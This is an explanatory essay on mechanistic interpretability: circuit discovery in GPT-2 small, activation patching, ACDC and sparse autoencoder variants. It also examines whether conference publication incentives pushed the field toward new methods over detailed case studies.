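# Academic publication incentives and mechanistic interpretability research

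## What is mechanistic interpretability, and how did it enter academic publishing?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Developers design the training process, but the network learns those computations from data, so developers usually cannot say how it arrives at an answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Other interpretability researchers build models simple enough to read directly, or try to identify which parts of an input influenced one decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic work as research into how a network solves a whole class of problems.

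The field grew up on blogs and forums, and its papers began to reach the major machine learning conferences in 2023.

### One sentence inside GPT-2 small

One example introduces most of the field's vocabulary. GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

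The model splits the text into tokens (here, roughly words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each. Twelve layers update these lists one after another. Each layer contains twelve *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block called an MLP, which works on each list separately. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

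A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for example that a name has already occurred. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron sometimes represents a feature, but often it does not, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model they studied responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

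The easiest way to look for a feature is with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave a probe the 768 numbers that enter one of GPT-2 small's later layers and trained it to predict whether the model would fail at the name task. They counted a success only when the model continued with the right name, which is a stricter test than scoring Mary above John. The model failed on about a fifth of their sentences. The probe scored 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a result shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

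*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For the Mary sentence, a researcher runs the model on the original text and saves its activations. The researcher then chooses a second text that differs in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The model runs on this text with one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last word, replaced by the value saved from the first run. If the prediction shifts from John towards Mary, the patched activation carried information about who was giving and who was receiving. Repeating the test for each head maps where that information travels.

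The choice of second text limits what patching can reveal. If the second text replaces Mary with Alice, patching finds where the model stores the names themselves, but it misses any component that the swap doesn't affect, even one that is important to the task. The direction of copying also matters. Patching from the original run into the altered one shows which components are enough to restore the right answer, while patching the other way shows which ones the model needs to keep it. The two results differ whenever the network has redundant components, because disabling one of two redundant heads has little effect.

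Wang and colleagues used a finer version of patching, which isolates the effect of one head on another, and worked backwards from the prediction. They found a *circuit*, a part of the network that they claimed carries out this one behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The core of the circuit follows a simple rule, which is to find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. "Duplicate token heads" detect that John has appeared before. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use that information to make later heads attend less to John, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name into the prediction. Surprisingly, knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the model's margin for Mary over John by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took it over.

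*Faithfulness* is how closely a proposed circuit or explanation matches what the full model does. Wang and colleagues measured it using $F$, the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong name. For the full model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$. To test the circuit $C$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences about three unrelated people, which removes the information about who gave what to whom. The difference $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

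That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit without the backup heads did about as well on faithfulness, with a difference of 0.1. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original effect, which showed that the circuit was missing parts of the model that were doing the task.

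Attention heads are also just the parts that the architecture happens to supply, and a head, like a neuron, can do several jobs. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to find better parts. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

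$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

where $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the version rebuilt from features, and $c$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. On the name task, in a model called Pythia-410M, they could push the model's predictions to a given target by patching fewer of these features than a standard statistical decomposition required.

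In GPT-2 small the results are more mixed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found SAE features that made sense for the name task but gave less control over the model than features derived with labelled examples. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used an SAE with 24,576 features, one of which, automatically labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average 56 times more active when the model failed. It was responding to sentences in which John gave Mary "the keys", and the model got 93.3% of those wrong. Deleting the feature lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, so there was no sign that it had caused the errors. The hundred most informative SAE features also predicted failure no better than the plain probe (0.927 against 0.929). The probe was the *baseline*, a simpler or older method that a new one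 must beat for its result to be meaningful.

### From an online journal to the conferences

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term and the people who use it, he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier and were meeting growing scepticism. His group published in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal that has since stopped publishing. They planned to study InceptionV1, an image model with about 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. This work fit poorly into the standard paper format from the start. The natural unit of publication seemed to be a short paper on one circuit or a small family of features, which the group acknowledged in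 the thread's introduction was "a small and unusual topic" compared with normal machine learning papers.

Several of these researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic, which started its own Transformer Circuits thread in December 2021. The first paper, by Elhage and colleagues, studied *toy models*, which are networks small enough to analyse thoroughly. These were transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. A set of YouTube videos accompanied the paper, and a forum post titled *Transformer Circuits* shared the news and recommended the whole playlist.

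Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated through Discord servers, Slack groups and invitation-only workshops. Many of the researchers came from outside natural language processing, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They had often entered the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Some people in these circles argued against publishing at all, saying it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

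The move into academic venues began with a handful of papers. Wang and colleagues posted their circuit in November 2022 and presented it at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. At the same conference, Neel Nanda and colleagues presented their study of a small network that had learned modular addition using Fourier transforms. The sparse autoencoder paper appeared at ICLR a year later, with its authors in a different order, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

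The field then got its own workshops. The first was held in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organisers accepted 93 papers and noted that industry and academia still worked in largely separate circles, each with its own notation (ICML, 2024). The second, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop at ICML 2026.

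### The researchers who were already there

Computational linguists had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. This natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community published at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference, and in 2020 the ACL gave the subject a track at its main conference. Its members trained probes to find grammar in activations, studied attention patterns, and linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax. Even activation patching did not originate with the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. By 2023, the two communities were studying the same models with much the same tools, and the NLP researchers were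 publicly complaining that the mechanistic interpretability researchers ignored their work.

Yet many in the older group adopted the newer group's word. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrowest sense, it describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and in a looser sense, any research that looks at a model's internals. It can also mean work by the community that came out of AI safety, or all interpretability research, above all on language models. The older community adopted the word in this last sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe practical motives for doing so. The newcomers had energy and money, including millions in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do most good. The label also excited young researchers, and using it showed that one was part of the conversation.

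Both authors belong to this history, and their evidence on motives comes largely from social media posts and conversations with colleagues, so it is better read as informed testimony than as measurement. The change in usage is easy to confirm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the older community's workshop as a comparison of mechanistic interpretability techniques. The NeurIPS (2025) programme lists both Wiegreffe and Nanda as organisers of the 2025 workshop there.

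This history complicates any simple comparison of the field before and after 2023. Probes and neuron studies had already been going through peer review for years, but in 2023 a group of people whose habits had formed on forums began submitting papers in earnest. Grants and students were also incentives in those years, alongside publications.

### How a conference selects papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, not in journals. Authors submit a paper by a fixed deadline, usually limited to eight or nine pages plus appendices. The organisers send it to several reviewers, most of whom also submit papers themselves. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The reviewers write comments and give scores, the authors get a short time to reply, and a more senior reviewer considers all of this and recommends a decision. Most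 submissions are rejected. IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025* reports that the conference accepted 24.5% of about 21,575 submissions that year. Reviewers at almost every venue look for originality. The call for the 2024 ICML workshop listed originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance as criteria, and told authors that reviewers need not read appendices. MINT's *Call for Papers* (2024), from another workshop that year, asked reviewers about originality, significance and clarity. Workshops are more lenient than conferences. The ICML one welcomed negative results and software, and because it was non-archival, authors could present a paper there and still submit it to a conference afterwards. A paper in a main conference's proceedings counts for more than a workshop paper when a student applies for a job or a professor applies for promotion.

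Two claims about this system are in dispute. One is that its rewards distorted mechanistic interpretability, because researchers who needed acceptances turned to new methods, benchmark scores and experiments they could finish before the deadline, and neglected slow, detailed studies of how a model works. The other is that its norms brought rigor to a field in which anyone could post a result to a forum without a baseline, a statistical test or code that others could run. Both can be true, because a reviewer may make an author add a probe as a baseline and, in the same review, mark the paper down for explaining only one circuit in one small model.

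## How could publication rewards change what researchers study?

Reviewers can change what a field publishes without changing what researchers study. Suppose they accept method papers, whose main contribution is a new technique, more readily than case studies, which describe one model, behaviour or component in detail. Method papers will then make up more of the proceedings, even if researchers write as many case studies as before. The rejected work remains available as preprints and forum posts, so anyone can see this selection by comparing those with the proceedings.

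Researchers also anticipate reviewers' objections, and may never begin a case study if they expect to hear that it isn't new enough. Counts of rejected manuscripts would miss such a study.

Publication rewards can also change a field more slowly, by affecting who stays in it. Junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French national research agency in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. If hiring committees in machine learning count papers in the same way, researchers whose projects take years will leave more often, and newcomers will be trained by those who remain. This matters in mechanistic interpretability, which grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda. People who never submit a paper can also copy academics' tastes in research,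 so comparing academics with outsiders may understate the effect of publication rewards.

### A simulation in which nobody cheats

The hiring figures come from *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which uses a computer simulation to test whether competition for careers and the copying of successful habits are enough to degrade research. The simulated scientists never cheat or respond to incentives. Each of 100 laboratories has its own habits, and the habits that lead to publications become more common.

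A laboratory has a *power* $W$, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and an *effort* $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for rigor. Rigor takes time, so at each step a laboratory starts a study with probability

$$h(e) = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$$

Rigor also prevents mistakes. The probability that a laboratory finds support for a false hypothesis is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)e}$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Excluding replications, a laboratory therefore publishes an average of $h(e)\,[0.1W + 0.9\alpha]$ papers per step.

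The laboratories start with $W = 0.8$ and effort $e = 75$, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. The formula then yields 0.078 papers per step, 36% of which report false findings. Lowering effort to 15 raises the false positive rate to 20% and output to 0.199 papers per step, of which 69% are false. The lower-effort laboratory therefore publishes about two and a half times as much. Working faster accounts for only a factor of 1.2, and the rest comes from false positives that journals accept.

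Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of laboratories in which one closes and another opens after every step. The program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the highest payoff so far, occasionally making a small random change to the copy's habits. They ran the simulation for a million steps, 50 times for each setting. When they held statistical power constant and let effort vary, effort collapsed and false discoveries multiplied.

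They then tried to prevent the decline in effort by making every replication publishable, at half the value of a new result, and penalizing a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate by 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. Forcing half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it. Frequent replication can leave careful laboratories better off on average, but a few careless ones escape detection and earn the highest scores. Because the program copies the highest-scoring of ten laboratories, these lucky few have the most descendants.

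For evidence from real science, the two researchers collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. Power did not improve over the period, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. The researchers call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories differ in how carefully they work but not in what they study. For mechanistic interpretability, it therefore supports a worry about falling rigor much more directly than a worry about neglected case studies. Smaldino and McElreath raise the second worry, noting that hard problems can take years to yield anything publishable and that people who pursue them may end up without jobs, but they didn't simulate it. The simulation also treats every hypothesis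 as either true or false, whereas a circuit that keeps 87% of a model's performance doesn't fit either category. Their result depends on journals refusing negative findings and on publication counts deciding who gets copied. They acknowledge that in some fields the importance of a topic, the quality of the work and the esteem of colleagues may be enough to offset the pressure to publish.

### Faults in machine learning papers

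In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt looked for similar damage in machine learning. They described four faults, taking most of their examples from established researchers and some from their own papers.

Authors present speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalisation, a technique that helps networks train, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". They never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to check the claim, yet later papers repeated it as fact. Authors also change several things at once without testing which change produced the gain. When Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of reported improvements in language modelling, they found that the gains came from better-tuned settings, and that a barely modified design from 1997 performed best.

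Other authors use mathematics to impress. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations, because equations persuade reviewers that a paper has depth. The paper that introduced the training algorithm Adam contained a convergence theorem of doubtful relevance, and other researchers later found that its proof was wrong. The last fault is loose language, such as calling a score on one dataset "reading comprehension". Lipton and Steinhardt count "interpretability" among the words that different papers use for unrelated things.

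Untested explanation is probably the most serious of these problems for mechanistic interpretability, because the field's results are explanations. A plausible story about a circuit can pass review without being tested, as the internal covariate shift explanation of batch normalization did.

The examples show that the faults exist, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. Lipton and Steinhardt say that peer review places "a premium on technical novelty", and that authors add complexity "perhaps to satisfy reviewers", but they measured neither. They label their discussion of causes as speculation, and they also discuss complacency after rapid progress, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and the attention of journalists and investors. Some readers of their drafts replied that a fast, noisy literature may advance a field more quickly than a slow, clean one. For example, the 2012 paper that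 made neural networks dominant in image recognition skipped the tests that would have isolated its useful parts, and waiting for them might not have been worth the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that better practice often takes only a few extra days of experiments. That is a good answer about missing tests, but it doesn't apply to a year-long study of one mechanism.

### An illustration: one long project or three short ones

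A hypothetical student with one year could spend all of it on a case study or write three method papers that take four months each. In this example, each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, which is close to recent rates at NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes that year's rate, about one in four, as on par with previous years. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%.

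If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, the case study yields an expected 0.25 publications and the three method papers yield $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. The chance that reviewers accept at least one of the method papers is $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%. The case study would need a 75% chance of acceptance to match the method papers' expected number of publications.

This leaves out resubmission. If the student sends a rejected case study to two more conferences at the same odds, its chance of eventual acceptance also reaches 58%. The method papers can be resubmitted too, so the gap in expected papers remains (0.58 against 1.73), but resubmission considerably lowers the risk that the student with the case study finishes with no accepted paper.

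Quality and citations could narrow the gap further, or close it. Reviewers consider quality, and a year of careful work may well produce a paper that most of them would accept. One widely cited paper can also help a career more than three that few people read. The project durations are assumptions too, since some methods take years to develop and a student can finish a small case study in weeks. The calculation gives a reason to prefer short projects only where committees count papers and reviewers don't reward the extra depth of longer projects.

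Conference organisers clearly believe that some authors aim for quantity. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announce measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook warns authors that two papers may both be rejected if publishing one would make the other too incremental. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits every author to 20 submissions, and anyone who has never published at a major AI conference to one. The limit of 20 would not affect the imaginary student's plan, but the limit of one would, because a newcomer with a single submission has more reason to spend the year on it.

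NeurIPS has also changed what it asks reviewers to value. Authors now choose a contribution type, with options including negative results and risky ideas with preliminary evidence. NeurIPS also asks reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty to point to the earlier work. No type covers detailed studies of a single system, so a circuit analysis would normally go under "General" and compete with all the other papers there.

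### What researchers said about publishing

Nanda wrote *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* in autumn 2022, when the first few mechanistic papers had just gone to ICLR for review. He recommended an article about how to visualise a network's weights and wanted more papers on such questions, but said that researchers rarely had an incentive to publish them. When a reader asked why people in AI safety dismissed the much larger academic literature on interpretability, Nanda replied that mechanistic work is hard to do rigorously, doesn't suit benchmarks (fixed tasks and scores for comparing methods), and often gives qualitative results. He also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", with no agreed techniques or standards of progress, which made papers hard to review and publish. He added that even academics who don't care about publications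 have students who need them, and that a good supervisor should probably steer a student away from work that is much harder to publish.

Nanda's reply describes anticipation and career pressure precisely, but he was explaining why academics had stayed away from the field. He wrote before they arrived in numbers, so his reply can't show that they changed the field afterwards. He was also unsure of his explanation, and acknowledged that academic work might be excellent and that he might simply be prejudiced. Sharkey (2025) disputes his premise that the field is pre-paradigmatic in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. If the field already had its own standards when Nanda wrote, the difficulty may have been that conference reviewers didn't share them.

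In a 2023 forum argument, anonymous critics faulted Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, for publishing too little in academic venues. Nanda replied that seriously aiming for publication takes more than 10 to 20% of a project's time. One of the critics said that turning a rough preprint into a published paper can take 10 to 20% of the time, but that this often made the work considerably clearer and more rigorous. The critic estimated that no more than 5% was pure waste, such as reformatting or running an experiment with a known outcome to satisfy a reviewer.

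Much of the disagreement is about when the burden of publishing begins. The critic counted the work that follows the research. Nanda approved of careful writing and good evidence, and thought the largest burden came from fitting results and narrative to what reviewers look for. He said this burden could become extreme if researchers also chose their projects to suit reviewers. His own paper on modular addition was less affected because he decided to publish only after doing the research. Even so, he had to reshape the story considerably, and he regretted that the phrase "progress measures" ended up in the title. Both figures are personal impressions, and Nanda described himself as biased against academia.

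### Other explanations and how to tell them apart

If publication pressure changed the field's topics, the change should be largest among people who need papers, such as doctoral students and untenured professors. It should also be clearer in their conference submissions than in the work they post elsewhere. Several other causes could produce the same overall trend but different patterns within it.

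Researchers may be following striking results from a few influential laboratories rather than responding to publication rewards. In the 2023 argument, Nanda said that Chris Olah and his collaborators had quite possibly done most of the interpretability work that mattered for safety, and he thought Anthropic was probably right not to pursue academic publication. If such laboratories set the direction, interest in a method should jump soon after they announce a result, as sharply among forum writers and company staff as among students. The wave of sparse autoencoder papers is one test case. If publication pressure were driving the work, academics would keep producing variants after people outside academia had moved on.

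Funders could have a similar influence, but grants reach only some researchers in a department. If funders caused a topic to grow, work on it should increase after a call for proposals, mainly among grant recipients, while colleagues who face the same reviewers keep studying what they did before. NeurIPS now requires accepted papers to list outside funding from the 36 months before submission, which should make this comparison easier.

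Small models may be popular because they are cheap and anyone can download them. In *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), Daniel Tan says the field needs comparatively little computing power and gives very quick feedback, which draws in many junior researchers. If so, a hobbyist who never submits a paper would choose small models too. Academics would move to larger ones when they got better hardware or when a company released a model's weights, even if reviewers' tastes stayed the same.

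MATS, a mentoring programme that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, runs for a fixed number of months, and Nanda is one of its mentors. If such programmes explain the short projects, project length should match programme length and topics should match the mentor's interests, even in projects that only become blog posts. If conference pressure explains them, work should cluster before submission deadlines. The two explanations are hard to separate when a programme ends shortly before a deadline.

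Companies also have commercial reasons to care about interpretability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that the law requires explanations for some kinds of decision, which limits the use of opaque models, and that interpretability can help scientists learn from models trained on DNA and protein data. Commercial demand inside companies should favour tools that work on products in use, whether or not researchers there publish. It gives them little reason to keep producing small variations on a method that no customer uses.

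Researchers may also have changed their minds about what works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. He gives the likely effect on safety as the reason for the change. If researchers are changing direction for reasons like this, the shift should follow disappointing results and appear even among well-funded people with secure jobs. If it does, a decline in slow, detailed studies does not by itself show that conferences caused it.

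These groups overlap. The review of the field's open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, published in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, several nonprofits and MATS. A researcher in more than one group may answer to a funder, a mentor and a thesis committee in the same year. Comparing academic papers with company papers will therefore mix several causes together. It would be more informative to follow individual researchers as they move between a university and a company and see whether their choice of projects changes, since their interests and skills stay much the same.

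## Did rewards for novelty favour new methods over case studies?

Researchers have built many methods since 2022. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments, includes a library of 32 of these methods in eleven families. It is less clear whether reviewers' preference for novelty is the reason. Two series of methods are useful to examine closely because in both it is fairly clear what each new version added and who built it.

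### From a hand-built circuit to automatic search

For the name task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used a finer version of patching called *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence like the one about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced on a sentence with three random names. They made this replacement only on the direct route from that head to one chosen destination. If the gap between the scores for Mary and John shrank, the route had carried information that the prediction depended on. The gap shrank most for the three name movers when the destination was the final prediction. The researchers then made those heads the destination and looked for the heads that influenced them.

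At each stage, the researchers also had to guess what the heads were doing and devise a test. To check that the name movers copied names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also found two heads that made the right answer less likely. They called these negative name movers and could only speculate that they might keep the model from being too confident.

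This work is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that most circuit research followed the same routine. A researcher picks a behaviour, with example texts and a score for how well the model does, and decides how finely to divide the model. The researcher then runs many patching experiments to remove every part that doesn't matter to the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates this last step.

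ACDC treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output, it takes each edge in turn and replaces what flows along it with the values from a corrupted text. It deletes the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the part of the graph that remains, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of predictions differ. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

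Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five circuits whose contents they already knew. Three came from language models and two from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. Their best-known result concerns a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. At the level of detail they used, the model has about 32,000 edges. ACDC kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These covered all five types of component in the hand-built circuit, but only about a quarter of its 262 edges.

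By their count, the name task uses 1,041 edges. One ACDC run recovered nine heads in eight minutes, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but it missed the negative name movers. With a lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and included the negative name movers, along with several heads that aren't in the original circuit. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, ACDC's circuit had 34 edges and the hand-built one had 37. ACDC also showed for the first time how one of the heads fitted into the circuit for this task.

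The results depended heavily on the settings. On the name task, ACDC's accuracy at picking out the known edges fell from 0.869 to 0.589 (0.5 is guessing) when it judged edges by the gap between the two names instead of by $D_{KL}$. Conmy and colleagues also warned that the hand-built circuits probably include edges that don't matter and leave out some that do. An algorithm's result may therefore be correct even where it differs from the hand-built circuit.

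ACDC still has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, removed that cost with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge at once. The estimate for an edge is

$$\left|(z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right|$$

where $z$ is the value that the edge carries on the original text, $z'$ its value on the corrupted one, and $F$ the score on the task. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find slopes, supply the numbers for all the edges. The method then sorts them and keeps the top $k$. Because this is a straight-line approximation, it fails where the slope is zero. That rules out ACDC's preferred measure, since $D_{KL}$ is at its minimum, and therefore flat, when the model is still intact.

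Little of the mathematics was new. Nanda had described attribution patching on his blog earlier in 2023. Conmy and colleagues had adapted a 2019 technique for pruning attention heads to compare with ACDC, and noted that it was the same calculation as attribution patching apart from the sign.

Neither algorithm identifies what a head does. Someone still has to discover that a head copies names, and discoveries like that are most of what makes the original paper a case study. Faster searching could have led to more case studies, and Conmy and colleagues did use ACDC to outline a new circuit, for predicting gendered pronouns. But researchers also used the old circuit to try out techniques. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the name task in 2026 partly because a single token shows whether the model is right and because they could compare their results with earlier work. By then the circuit was so well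 known that GPT-5 could describe it from memory. In an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), it gets the name movers and S-inhibition heads right but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may only be recalling it, so people who build such agents now need unpublished case studies to test them.

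### Four repairs to the sparse autoencoder

The use of sparse autoencoders on language models began with an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, and Anthropic published a much larger study a few weeks later. A series of improved versions began to appear in spring 2024.

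The original design has a defect that follows from its training objective, which penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose that a single feature of true strength $x$ accounts for an activation. The SAE chooses its estimate $c$ to minimise $(x-c)^2 + \alpha c$, and the minimum is at

$$c = x - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The estimate is therefore lower than the feature's actual strength. With $x = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.9. Researchers call this shrinkage. A lower $\alpha$ reduces it, but then more features switch on and the explanation gets longer.

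Google DeepMind's *gated* SAE, from April 2024, uses one part of the network to determine which features are on and another to estimate how strong they are. The penalty applies only to the first part.

OpenAI's *TopK* version, from June 2024, drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ strongest features for each token, so the researcher sets the number of features directly instead of tuning $\alpha$. OpenAI also worked on "dead" features, which never switch on and waste capacity, and trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. One drawback is that a fixed $k$ gives a simple token as many features as a complicated one.

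*JumpReLU*, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024, is designed to remove weak false activations. In a standard SAE, lowering every value enough to remove them also weakens the genuine activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. Its penalty depends only on the number of active features, so it doesn't cause shrinkage, and that number can vary from token to token. The gated SAE had already achieved much of this with a more complicated design.

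The *Matryoshka* SAE addresses a different problem. As the set of features grows, general features tend to break up into special cases. A feature for words that start with S may stop responding to "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. The general feature then looks sensible but has unexpected gaps, which researchers call absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested sets of features, like Russian dolls. Each set has to rebuild the activations on its own, so the features in the smallest sets have to stay general. Two versions appeared on LessWrong in December 2024, and their creators wrote a joint paper for ICML 2025.

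These were all real defects, and more remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, also lists duplicate features and features that change when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. Each could support another paper. Probes went through a similar series of repairs before 2023. Critics showed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the simpler, better controlled probes that followed. Academics produced that series, while much of the work on SAEs came from companies. Any popular tool with known faults may attract a series of repairs, whoever uses it.

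### What the counts of papers show

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closest to comparing the numbers of new methods and case studies. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. The model classified 77% of the papers as claiming a new method as their main contribution. The share ranged from 75% to 80% across six conferences, but was 66% at the 2025 ACL conference, where the NLP interpretability community publishes.

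Only about a fifth of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and the researchers don't give a separate figure for those. However, the mechanistic share rose from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. If only a quarter of mechanistic papers had been method papers, against 80% of the rest, the overall share of method papers would have fallen from about 76% to 64%. Instead, it rose from 76% to 80%. This rough comparison suggests that case studies were probably not much more common among mechanistic papers than among the rest at these conferences, although two conferences two years apart are weak evidence.

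A bigger difficulty is that the researchers asked Gemini whether a paper proposes a new method or mainly analyses existing methods. A study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence does neither, because it analyses a model. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand, drawn at random from all twenty questions, and agreed with 88% of them, but perhaps only one or two of the 25 were answers to this question.

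An older count had very different results. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 50 papers for *From Insights to Actions* (2024). These were the most-cited interpretability and analysis papers in a citation network they built outwards from the ACL and EMNLP conferences of 2018 to 2023. Of the 50, 40% had analysis as a theme, 32% had evaluation as a main contribution, and 26% included new methods. They also asked researchers which papers had influenced their own work. Nearly a quarter of the 29 papers named more than once proposed new methods.

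Comparing the 26% with the 66% from ACL 2025 doesn't show that methods took over once the mechanistic researchers arrived, because the two counts cover different kinds of papers. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the most-cited papers, which are unusual by definition, while Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at every relevant paper that a conference accepted. "Analysis" is also much broader than a case study, since it includes any probing experiment on a language model. The older count does suggest that analysis papers were well cited, at least in computational linguistics.

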